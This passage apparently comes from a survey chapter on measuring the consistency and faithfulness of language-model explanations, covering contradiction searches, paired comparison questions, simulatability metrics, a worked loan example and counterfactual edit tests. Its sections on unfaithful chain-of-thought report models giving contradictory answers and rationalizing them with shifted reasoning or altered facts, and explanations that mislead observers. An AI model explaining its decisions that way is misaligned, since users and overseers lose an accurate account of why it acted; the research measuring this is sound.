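Early work on contradictions searched for them automatically. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, tested models that explained their answers on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering common-sense questions. Their search had four steps:

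1. Take one of the model's explanations, such as "A dirt bike is a motorbike."
2. Write statements that contradict it, by adding or removing "not", swapping an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or replacing the last noun with an unrelated one.
3. Have a second model work backwards from each statement to an input that might elicit it.
4. Give that input to the first model and check whether its new explanation is one of the contradictory statements.

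In one case, the input described a man riding a dirt bike. The model accepted "A man is on a motorbike" with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but rejected "The man is riding a motorbike" with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

On the sentence task, the search found at least one contradiction for 3.1% of test cases with one model and 12.9% with another. On the common-sense task, the rates were below 1%. These rates are minimums, because a better search finds more contradictions. With the second model on the sentence task, an older method took ten days to find contradictions for 2.2% of the same test cases, while the new search took 40 minutes to find them for 12.9%.

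More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On the common-sense task, people rated one model's explanations at 0.55 out of 1 and another's at 0.43, but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of cases with the higher-rated model and 0.42% with the other. A contradiction can mean either that the model decided badly or that it misdescribed how it decided, as Jang and colleagues note, and the test can't distinguish the two.

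### The same comparison asked both ways

A later design needs no search because the evaluator builds the potential contradiction into the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that gives the same answer to both has argued for two incompatible conclusions.

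The study used 4,834 pairs of questions about matters such as the release dates of films and the locations of places, after filtering out ambiguous ones. Fifteen models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Since ordinary mistakes would also produce some matching answers, a pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
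- Across all questions making the same kind of comparison, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Suppose a model tends to answer "yes" when asked whether one book is longer than another. It correctly answers "yes" to one question all ten times, but when the books are reversed, it correctly answers "no" only three times out of ten. The pair counts because the accuracies differ by 70 points and the errors match the model's tendency to answer "yes".

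The share of such pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. It was lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs), for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its answer. All these models are now old.

A model can justify contradictory answers to related questions by changing its reasoning or the facts it cites. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. It also usually answered no to the reverse question, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models changed a fact instead, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

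The three conditions apply only to the answers, so the rate doesn't measure how strongly the explanations conflict. The rate would also include a model that gives the same reasoning both times but fails to reverse its answer. Each explanation could also be accurate, if the wording of the question affects which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they don't consider the question settled.

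Mayne and colleagues object that tests based on errors stop working as models improve, because a model that knows the facts will answer both questions correctly however bad its explanations are. The objection is strong for a model with two flagged pairs out of 4,834, but the rate of flagged pairs depends on more than accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but their rates were 1.84% and 0.45%.

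### Predicting the verdict on a changed case

A prediction test works even when the model makes no mistakes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) developed an early version for free-text explanations, and *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh et al., 2024) used it to measure consistency. First, a language model writes questions related to the original question and its explanation. An observer, either a person or another language model, then infers the answer that the explanation implies for each one. Finally, the model under test answers the questions, and its score is the share of its answers that match the observer's. For example, if a model explains that sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", the observer infers that it will also answer yes for penguins, so an answer of no counts as a mismatch.

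In the 2024 study, LLaMA-2-13B's answers matched on 76.1% of related questions, averaged over seven yes-or-no datasets. They matched on only 73.7% of exact paraphrases of the original questions. The 2023 study found match rates between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions. The match rate depends on the content of the explanation. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

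Many explanations imply nothing about a given question. "Omnivores can eat meat" is no help in predicting whether a model thinks pigs can use chopsticks. The metric therefore needs two numbers:

coverage = related inputs for which the explanation implies a verdict ÷ all related inputs

precision = implied verdicts that match the model's actual verdicts ÷ all implied verdicts

The match rates above from the 2023 study measure precision. Coverage on the general-knowledge questions was at most 59%, even though the researchers had prompted language models to write questions that the explanations would cover. They also measured generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the covered questions. A claim about what all humans eat is more general than a claim about one religious group because it covers more varied questions.

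Precision had almost no correlation with generality or plausibility. Its correlation with plausibility was 0.01. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so noise in those ratings can't explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

### Changing the loan application

Suppose the application in the loan example shows a debt ratio of 48%, a short credit history and one missed payment. The evaluator lowers the ratio to 30% and changes nothing else. R4 gives the short history as the only reason for refusal, so it implies another refusal. R1 and R3 each give two reasons, one of which no longer applies. Neither indicates whether the remaining reason would be enough on its own, so they imply no decision on the changed application.

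The table adds three more changes. Under the table's rules, an explanation implies "deny" if all its reasons still apply, "approve" if none do, and nothing if only some do. The second rule goes beyond strict entailment, since a lender could have other reasons that it didn't mention, but an applicant would probably read a refusal that way. The last column gives invented verdicts for a model whose decisions in fact depend only on the debt ratio.

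| Change to the application | R1 | R3 | R4 | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower debt ratio | nothing | nothing | deny | approve |
| Longer credit history | nothing | deny | approve | deny |
| No missed payment | deny | nothing | deny | deny |
| Lower debt ratio and longer history | approve | nothing | approve | approve |
| **Coverage** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| **Precision** | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | |

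R2 gives the same reasons as R1 and would get the same scores. R1 and R3 have perfect precision, although each includes a reason that played no part in the decision. Lowering only the debt ratio would expose these irrelevant reasons, but R1 and R3 imply nothing about that case. That case matters most to an applicant who wants to know whether paying down debt would be enough.

If R1 had also included the claim that either reason was sufficient for refusal, its coverage would rise to 1, but its precision would fall to 0.75 because it would wrongly imply refusal after the debt ratio came down. Vague explanations can therefore score higher on precision alone, so evaluators should report coverage as well.

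The evaluator can also use the table to compare the explanations with one another. R3 and R4 imply opposite verdicts for the applicant with a longer history. R1 and R4 do not imply opposite verdicts for any applicant in the table, even though R4 rejects one of R1's reasons.

### Prediction with and without the explanation

High precision doesn't prove that an explanation was useful, because the observer might have predicted the verdicts without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions.

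They took 1,000 pairs of related inputs from each of seven datasets. Six were public datasets containing records of people such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the task was to classify each person, for example as having heart disease or not. The researchers grouped numbers such as age into ranges and paired each record with others that differed in at most two features. They also required the records near each original to have a mix of correct labels. The seventh dataset, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, came from a program that generated scenarios.

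Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that editing one feature at a time can produce, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Allowing two features to change also tests whether an explanation captures how they interact. The limit of two keeps the new case close enough to the original for the explanation to be relevant.

Eighteen models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, classified the cases and explained their answers. Five other language models acted as observers, although some of them were also among the 18. Each observer saw the original case, the model's verdict on it and the changed case, and predicted the new verdict. It then predicted again with the explanation added. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

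normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the observers. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain is 9.55 ÷ 27.5, or 34.7%. The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with model size.

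The gains varied widely between tasks, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

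Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition doesn't require that the observers were right beforehand, so some of these explanations may only have failed to help.

The model's randomness limits the gain, because nobody can reliably predict a verdict that varies between runs. The researchers estimated this limit by sampling two models repeatedly and assuming an observer who always predicts each model's most common verdict. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but their measured gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

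### How much of the gain is specific to the model

Some of the gain comes from correcting observers' tendency to predict changes that do not happen. When a model's verdict stayed the same, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for observers with it. Any text that defends the original verdict might have this effect, whether or not it describes how the model decided.

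Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same verdict. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across five families, the advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 5% to 12% of the gain.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The difference is statistically solid, but explanations from another competent model provide most of the gain. The explanations could still be faithful, since different models may well decide such cases in similar ways.

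Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such privilege in a different setting. They collected unexpected behaviors, mostly from real user conversations, and measured which changes to the prompt affected them. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They also trained models to predict the effects of such edits. A model trained on data about itself did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

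Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong. This casts doubt on whether the positive result on simple classification extends to more complex behavior.

### What the observer already knows

Stronger observers gain less from an explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' study, observer accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen 3 32B and from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain narrows the relative gap, but Qwen's gain is still larger, at 34% compared with 23%.

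Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made a similar comparison on general-knowledge questions. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 0.32 on average and a stronger judge's by 0.16. People also predicted better with explanations. The gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added background facts, the stronger judge was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. Scores from different observers or different kinds of related input are therefore not comparable.

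An observer's knowledge can also make a good explanation look bad. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model will use for the dollar bill. If that weight is wrong, the prediction fails even though the model compared weights as it had explained. Chen and colleagues (2023) told observers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, which makes judgments more uniform but doesn't remove this problem.

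Observers may also ignore the explanation and do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Observers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference.

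In the loan example, an observer who knows that lenders dislike debt could predict many verdicts without reading R1. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation accounts for this, but if that accuracy is already high, the explanation could help in only a few cases. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model makes errors, since those cases reveal how the model is peculiar.

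### Explanations that give the answer away

If the observer is predicting the verdict on the original case, an explanation that starts with "Denied because" makes the task trivial. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a score that controls for how much an explanation reveals the output. Testing on related inputs largely avoids the problem, because their verdicts may differ from the original. Mayne and colleagues also show observers the original verdict in both conditions, so an explanation gets no credit for repeating it.

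Leakage can return when evaluators try to stop observers from doing the task themselves. Evaluators may replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the observer has to learn what each label means from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. Their deliberately empty explanation, which associated each label with its class, such as "surgeon", beat every real explanation method they tested. Similarly, if an evaluator replaced "approve" and "deny" with "A" and "B", the phrase "the debt ratio is too high" would reveal which letter meant refusal, even if debt had nothing to do with the decision.

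### Passing an explanation to other models

An evaluator can also keep the input the same and change the model. Pal and colleagues replaced each model's own reasoning with text from another model and then asked for an answer. To limit leakage, a separate language model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the text. Sharing reasoning made models agree far more often on medical calculations. On a second task, finding the instruction that links a set of examples, agreement rose much less, from 54% to 62%, even when several models had written the reasoning together.

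The models often agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the medical questions correctly with no reasoning text, but only 26% when given reasoning from OpenThinker-7B, a weaker model. Training can also raise agreement without improving answers. After one small model underwent reinforcement learning on the medical task, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 0.11 to 0.39, while their average accuracy stayed at about 0.3.

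In a survey, 15 researchers tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement, though the comparison covered only four sources of reasoning. In the loan example, every model might refuse the loan when given R1 without the word "Denied", but that wouldn't establish that debt or credit history caused the original refusal.

### Explicit rules and admitted uncertainty

Prediction tests reward explanations that state explicit, general rules. "We refuse anyone whose debt ratio is above 40%, whatever their credit history" predicts a refusal for every applicant above the limit, so it scores well if the model follows that rule. "Denied because of weaknesses in the application" can score well on agreement between runs, but it would barely help an observer predict other decisions. Brevity can also help. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users averaged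 135 words and produced higher gains than their full reasoning, which averaged 722.

A decision that depends on many weak considerations is harder to put into a rule, so an accurate account of it may score below a simple rule that is right most of the time. Admitting uncertainty also doesn't raise the normalized gain. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that the outcomes were equal and that it had chosen "arbitrarily". That explanation may have been accurate, but it couldn't help an observer predict the next choice.

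## Where the metrics disagree and why

The table shows R1's scores against each of the other loan explanations. As before, factor overlap counts either every factor mentioned or only those given as reasons.

| Metric | R1–R2, paraphrase | R1–R3, one reason changed | R1–R4, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Jaccard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Factor Jaccard, mentions | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Factor Jaccard, reasons | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
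| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Step agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole-text entailment | mutual entailment | neutral | contradiction |

Word overlap and whole-text entailment rank the three pairs in opposite orders. A lender that tracked only word overlap would treat R4 as nearly a copy of R1, and R2 as a different explanation.

### What produces each reversal

R2 ranks last on word Jaccard but first on factor Jaccard because the two metrics apply the same formula to different units, words and factors.

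However, comparing only the factors that explanations cite can miss differences in reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025), a study of how people explain whether one sentence follows from another, describes two annotators who highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Their explanations would match perfectly on cited factors. Similarly, two explanations of a lending decision could both cite "income", one because it is too low and the other because it is irregular.

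The choice of unit also matters with current models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Each model listed its observations, gave a quotation for each, said which answer each supported, and then named the deciding factor. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the evidence in pairs of explanations of 2,854 documents, and two people checked its matching. Different models mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less on which piece was decisive. Counting shared evidence would therefore show more agreement than comparing decisive factors in the same explanations.

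R3 and R4 swap ranks because the metrics handle negation differently. Negation barely changes word overlap, and factor Jaccard over reasons counts a denied factor the same as an unmentioned one. In a whole-text entailment test, the one denial outweighs everything the two texts have in common.

Rank agreement is the only metric that puts R3 first, because it depends on the order of the clauses. Swapping the two clauses of R2 would raise its rank agreement with R1 from 0 to 1 and leave every other row of the table unchanged.

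The four explanations don't differ much in detail, so we add a fifth to show the effect of detail: "Denied because the debt ratio is 48%, above the limit of 40%, and the credit history is short." It cites the same factors as R1 in the same order, so factor overlap and rank agreement are both 1. But its word Jaccard with R1 is 0.59, and its step agreement is 0.50 because R1's claim about the debt ratio doesn't entail the figures. R3, which replaces a reason instead of adding figures, gets almost the same scores, 0.56 and 0.50, so these two metrics barely distinguish the two kinds of change.

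### Length, templates and the number of reasons

Suppose some of the lender's notices end with "We have considered every part of this application carefully before making our decision," which gives no reason for the refusal. The table shows how the scores change if the program counts this sentence as a step.

| Pair | Word Jaccard | Factor Jaccard, reasons | Step agreement | Whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
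| R1 and an exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | mutual entailment |
| The same, with the sentence added to the copy | 0.48 | 1 | 0.80 | one-way entailment |
| R1 and R3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.50 | neutral |
| R1 and R3, with the sentence added to both | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.67 | neutral |

When only one of the two explanations includes the sentence, their word overlap falls by half, even though their reasons are identical. When both include it, the shared wording raises the word overlap of two explanations that have only one reason in common. As a result, the second pair scores far higher on word overlap than the first. Factor overlap is the only score that ignores the sentence in both cases.

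Shared text affects embeddings too. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 between a language model's internal representations of contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) embedded people's explanations together with the text they were explaining, and suggests that this made explanations of the same text look alike regardless of who wrote them. Putting the loan application before each explanation gives an entailment classifier useful context, but when an encoder embeds the combined text, the shared application may hide the differences the evaluator is looking for.

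The number of reasons in an explanation can by itself affect the scores. Suppose the debt ratio, the short credit history and the missed payment all count equally against the applicant. The prompt fixes how many of them to mention, and each run mentions a random selection of that size. The next table gives the average scores, assuming that the wording and order of the reasons never vary.

| Reasons per explanation | Word Jaccard | Factor Jaccard | Step agreement | Pairs with mutual entailment |
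|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The grounds for refusal are the same in every row, but factor overlap triples. Rank agreement, by contrast, would average 0.33 regardless of how many reasons the prompt asked for, if their order were also random.

Asking for more reasons raises the score here but would lower it for a model with one stable main reason, so scores from prompts that ask for different numbers of reasons aren't comparable.

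### How many runs and cases a score needs

Suppose that over many runs a model gives R1's reasons half the time, R3's a quarter of the time and R4's a quarter of the time. The factor Jaccard averaged over an unlimited number of pairs would be 0.58, but the score from only four runs could be quite different. The four loan explanations have exactly this mix and score 0.44, while about one in 14 sets of four runs would consist of identical lists and score 1.

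The table gives the standard deviation of this model's consistency score, which is roughly how far a score typically is from 0.58. The last column gives the figure an evaluator would get by treating all pairs as independent.

| Runs | Pairs | Actual standard deviation | If pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The pairs aren't independent because they share explanations. Thirty runs make 435 pairs but only 30 separate observations, so the error from assuming independence grows as the evaluator collects more runs.

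The mean pair score is unbiased in small samples, unlike entropy over groups. McCabe and colleagues show how easily a small sample misses a meaning with a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest would appear less than once in ten samples on average.

The evaluator usually wants a score for a whole set of applications, with an interval around it. The sound way to compute the interval is to resample cases, a form of bootstrap. From 50 applications, the program draws 50 at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each one together, and recomputes the overall mean. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. Pairs that share an explanation are always drawn or left out together, so their dependence does not distort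 the interval. The interval also reflects how much consistency varies between applications, which matters for any claim about future applications. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, computes its intervals this way, with defects as the cases.

Resampling the explanations within a case works less well because the program can draw the same text twice, and a text always matches itself. With four explanations, a quarter of the pairs would be a text paired with itself, which would push the score up.

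The same reasoning helps with planning. If the evaluator picks cases at random,

variance of the overall mean = (variance between cases + average variance of one case's score) ÷ number of cases

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose true scores vary between applications with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise within each case is as in the table. Ten runs on each of 50 applications give the overall mean a standard error of 0.031. Four runs on each of 125 applications also total 500 runs but reduce the standard error to 0.024.

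### Entailment and embeddings against human groupings

McCabe and colleagues tested both kinds of grouping against the work of one annotator, who sorted answers by meaning. They used 131 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had GPT-4o-mini answer each 100 times. On some questions the model's answers varied in meaning, and on others all 100 meant the same thing.

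They report three measures, each of which is 1 for a perfect match:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers on which the program and the annotator agree about whether the two belong together.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs that at least one of them put together. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the program's pairs that the annotator also made, and the annotator's pairs that the program also made.
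- Normalized mutual information measures how much one grouping tells us about the other.

Each table cell gives the Fowlkes–Mallows index, mutual information and pairwise agreement, in that order. The radius is the largest cosine distance at which the program links two answers directly.

| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model | 0.84 / 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.71 / 0.80 |
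| Entailment, NLI classifier | 0.84 / 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.61 / 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 / 0.71 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.65 / 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 / 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.60 / 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.25 / 0.76 |
| Embeddings, hierarchical grouping | 0.68 / 0.52 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.41 / 0.60 |

Entailment scores best on most measures, but embeddings with a small radius score nearly as well and have the best Fowlkes–Mallows index when there are several meanings. The radius matters more than the choice between the two approaches. At a radius of 0.15, the program merges answers that the annotator kept apart, and mutual information falls to 0.27. Finding a good radius requires some human labels.

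For questions whose answers all have one meaning according to the annotator, the mutual information is, by the usual convention, 1 if the program also makes a single group and 0 if it makes more. The figures therefore suggest that the language model kept all the answers together on about 71% of these questions and the NLI classifier on about 61%. On the rest, they split answers that the annotator considered consistent, although separating a single stray answer out of 100 is enough to reduce a question's score to 0.

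In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) compared the embedding and entailment approaches on 951 questions about medical images. They had no human groupings, so they measured how often a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one, using a language model to decide which answers were wrong. Neither approach was better overall. For the model Qwen2.5-VL on endoscopy images, embeddings did better when the answers were bare labels (0.768 against 0.741), and entailment did better when they were full sentences (0.833 against 0.806). For another model, LLaVA-Med, entailment did better in every setting on the same images. The comparison probably favors embeddings slightly, because the researchers tuned the embedding threshold for this measure but did not tune the entailment classifier.

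For Qwen's full-sentence answers about radiology images, putting the question in front of each answer lowered the result with embeddings from 0.663 to 0.631 and hardly changed the result with entailment. The drop is small, but it fits the other evidence that shared text hides differences between embeddings. More samples helped up to about 10 or 15 per question, which is enough to sort many questions by entropy but not to score a single case precisely.

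Both studies concern answers, which have one point to match, whereas two explanations can agree on one reason and differ on another. The result for full-sentence answers is a mild reason to prefer entailment for longer texts, but even those answers were far shorter than most explanations.

### Human groupings of explanations

*LiTEx* provides some evidence from human-written explanations. It took 1,002 sentence pairs, each with three explanations supporting the same label. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that something isn't mentioned or relying on a commonly known fact. On a separate sample, two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.86. In 61% of the items, the explanations used more than one kind of reasoning. On average, word overlap, BLEU, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity all fell as the number of kinds rose, as they should.

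Similarity scores can change little even when agreement on reasoning changes a lot. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) categorized the reasoning in explanations for items on which annotators could also choose different labels. In one dataset, the share of explanation pairs with the same kind of reasoning was 0.76 where all four annotators chose the same label and 0.50 where they chose three different ones. Average cosine similarity fell only from 0.53 to 0.48, and word overlap from 0.35 to 0.32. In a second dataset, cosine similarity followed agreement on reasoning more closely than agreement on labels, though the researchers call this finding tentative. These are averages over groups of items, and differences this small would be hard to see in any one case. The categories are also broader than individual reasons, so two explanations in the same category can point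 to different missing information.

A better test would use pairs of explanations that people have compared directly. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), researchers read 850 such pairs, each from one person who had judged the same statement once against a text and once against an image. Among the pairs where the label stayed the same, 234 gave similar reasons and 157 gave different ones. A good consistency metric should score the 234 well above the 157.

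### What human ratings can validate

Most studies that check automatic metrics against human judgment use ratings of quality rather than consistency. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) collected ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. BERTScore and BLEURT, a similar metric trained on human ratings, correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. *e-ViL* (2021) compared metrics with ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images. BERTScore was again among the best, but the highest correlation for any metric was only 0.293.

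*BenGER* (2026), which tests models on problems in German law, found the reverse ranking. On 45 solutions, word-overlap scores against a reference solution had correlations of about 0.7 with human grades, while embedding similarity reached only 0.32. Exact terms probably matter more in law than in everyday explanations. Some correlation was to be expected because the graders also marked against the reference solution, and length accounts for part of the correlation. Still, the 2021 finding doesn't hold for every kind of text.

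Length can distort human ratings as well. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that longer explanations got higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.458) and language models (0.506). A metric that rises with length could therefore match the ratings without measuring anything about the reasons.

Combining metrics may not bring them closer to human judgment. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that describe what change to the input would have altered the outcome. Standard metrics matched people's judgments only weakly, and models that predicted those judgments from several metrics often got worse as the researchers added more metrics.

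Quality ratings do not validate a consistency metric, because each rating applies to one explanation and consistency is a relation between two. R1 and R3 might both deserve full marks for clarity while giving the applicant different advice. Raters should instead judge whether two explanations give the same reasons.

A language model can answer that question at scale if people check a sample of its judgments. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, language models agreed well with 12 people about whether explanations of software failures identified the cause and suggested an action. They agreed less about brevity, but the people also disagreed with each other about it. A precise instruction doesn't guarantee reliable judgments, though. *Same Text, Different Numbers* gave seven models an explicit rule for scoring company transcripts: count the specific terms, such as names and dates, and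 divide by the length. The models' results had an average correlation of 0.23, the lowest of the study's 13 measures.

### Matching the metric to the question

To test whether two applicants with identical applications would be given the same reasons, the evaluator should compare the reasons cited and their directions, using a fixed list of factors and correcting for chance agreement. Order should count only if the prompt asks for a ranking. By this method, R1 and R2 match fully, R1 and R3 match on one reason, and the debt ratio in R4 counts as a disagreement. If applicants are likely to act on the main reason alone, the evaluator should also score agreement on that reason separately.

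A lender that has updated its model or edited its prompt needs to know whether its explanations have changed in substance. High word overlap can't settle this, because of cases like R4. Entailment between individual claims can, provided the evaluator reports the two directions separately. Old claims that the new text doesn't support are losses, and new claims that the old text doesn't support are additions. Compared with R1, the version with figures loses nothing and adds some detail, while R3 loses one reason and adds another. As in a paraphrase test, the lender needs a baseline, which it can get by counting losses and additions between pairs of old explanations.

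The contradiction rate tests whether two explanations can both be true, and no similarity score can replace it. Two explanations that share no reasons can pass this test. R1 and R4 fail it because they contradict each other about the applicant's debt ratio, so an applicant who received both would know that at least one was wrong.

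## Tests of faithfulness and how reliable they are

Consistency metrics compare a model's outputs with one another, so testing whether consistent explanations are also faithful requires a separate measure. Nobody can directly observe why a large language model refused a loan, for example, so researchers look for indirect evidence. They usually change something, such as a word in the application or a step in the reasoning, and check whether the model responds as its explanation implies.

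### Inserting a word

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues devised the counterfactual edit test in 2023. The evaluator records the model's verdict, inserts a word into the input and asks for a new verdict with an explanation. If the verdict changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, then approves it when the evaluator changes "works in a warehouse" to "works in a nearby warehouse". An explanation that cites only the applicant's steady income fails the test.

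*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about a man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left the question open. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping and didn't mention "greyish".

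Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, restate two weaknesses that the test's inventors acknowledged. The new word may draw the model's attention to another part of the input, which then determines the model's answer. A program that searches for the new word will also miss an explanation that expresses the same idea in other words.

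### Explanations that mention too much

A model can pass this test every time by copying the whole application into its explanation, since the copy includes whatever word the evaluator inserted. A later version uses many insertions and measures the correlation between how much each inserted word changed the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. Copying everything doesn't help in this version, because the explanation then mentions words that had little effect as often as influential ones.

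Siegel and colleagues applied both versions to 75 models and found that the correlation depends heavily on the length of the explanations. Random insertions rarely change a model's answer. On one common-sense task, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Nearly all the inserted words that an explanation could mention therefore have no effect on the answer, and a long explanation mentions many of them.

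The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version that only records whether the verdict changed. Let t be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f the share of harmless words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of harmless ones. Then

correlation = √k × (t − f) ÷ √((tk + f) × ((1 − t)k + 1 − f))

The table applies this formula to two invented models.

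| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Harmless words mentioned | Correlation if 1.4% of words are influential | Correlation if 50% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 30% | 3% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Detailed | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The model with concise explanations scores higher when influential words are rare, and the one with detailed explanations scores higher when they are common, even though neither model's way of explaining has changed. In the real experiments, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when asked for concise explanations.

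Siegel and colleagues propose asking each model for explanations at several levels of detail, plotting t against f for each level, and measuring the area under the curve. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions are unrelated to what influenced its answers, and 1 if they match perfectly. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. The researchers caution that they used common-sense tasks, where an accurate model can probably give its real reasons and still be convincing.

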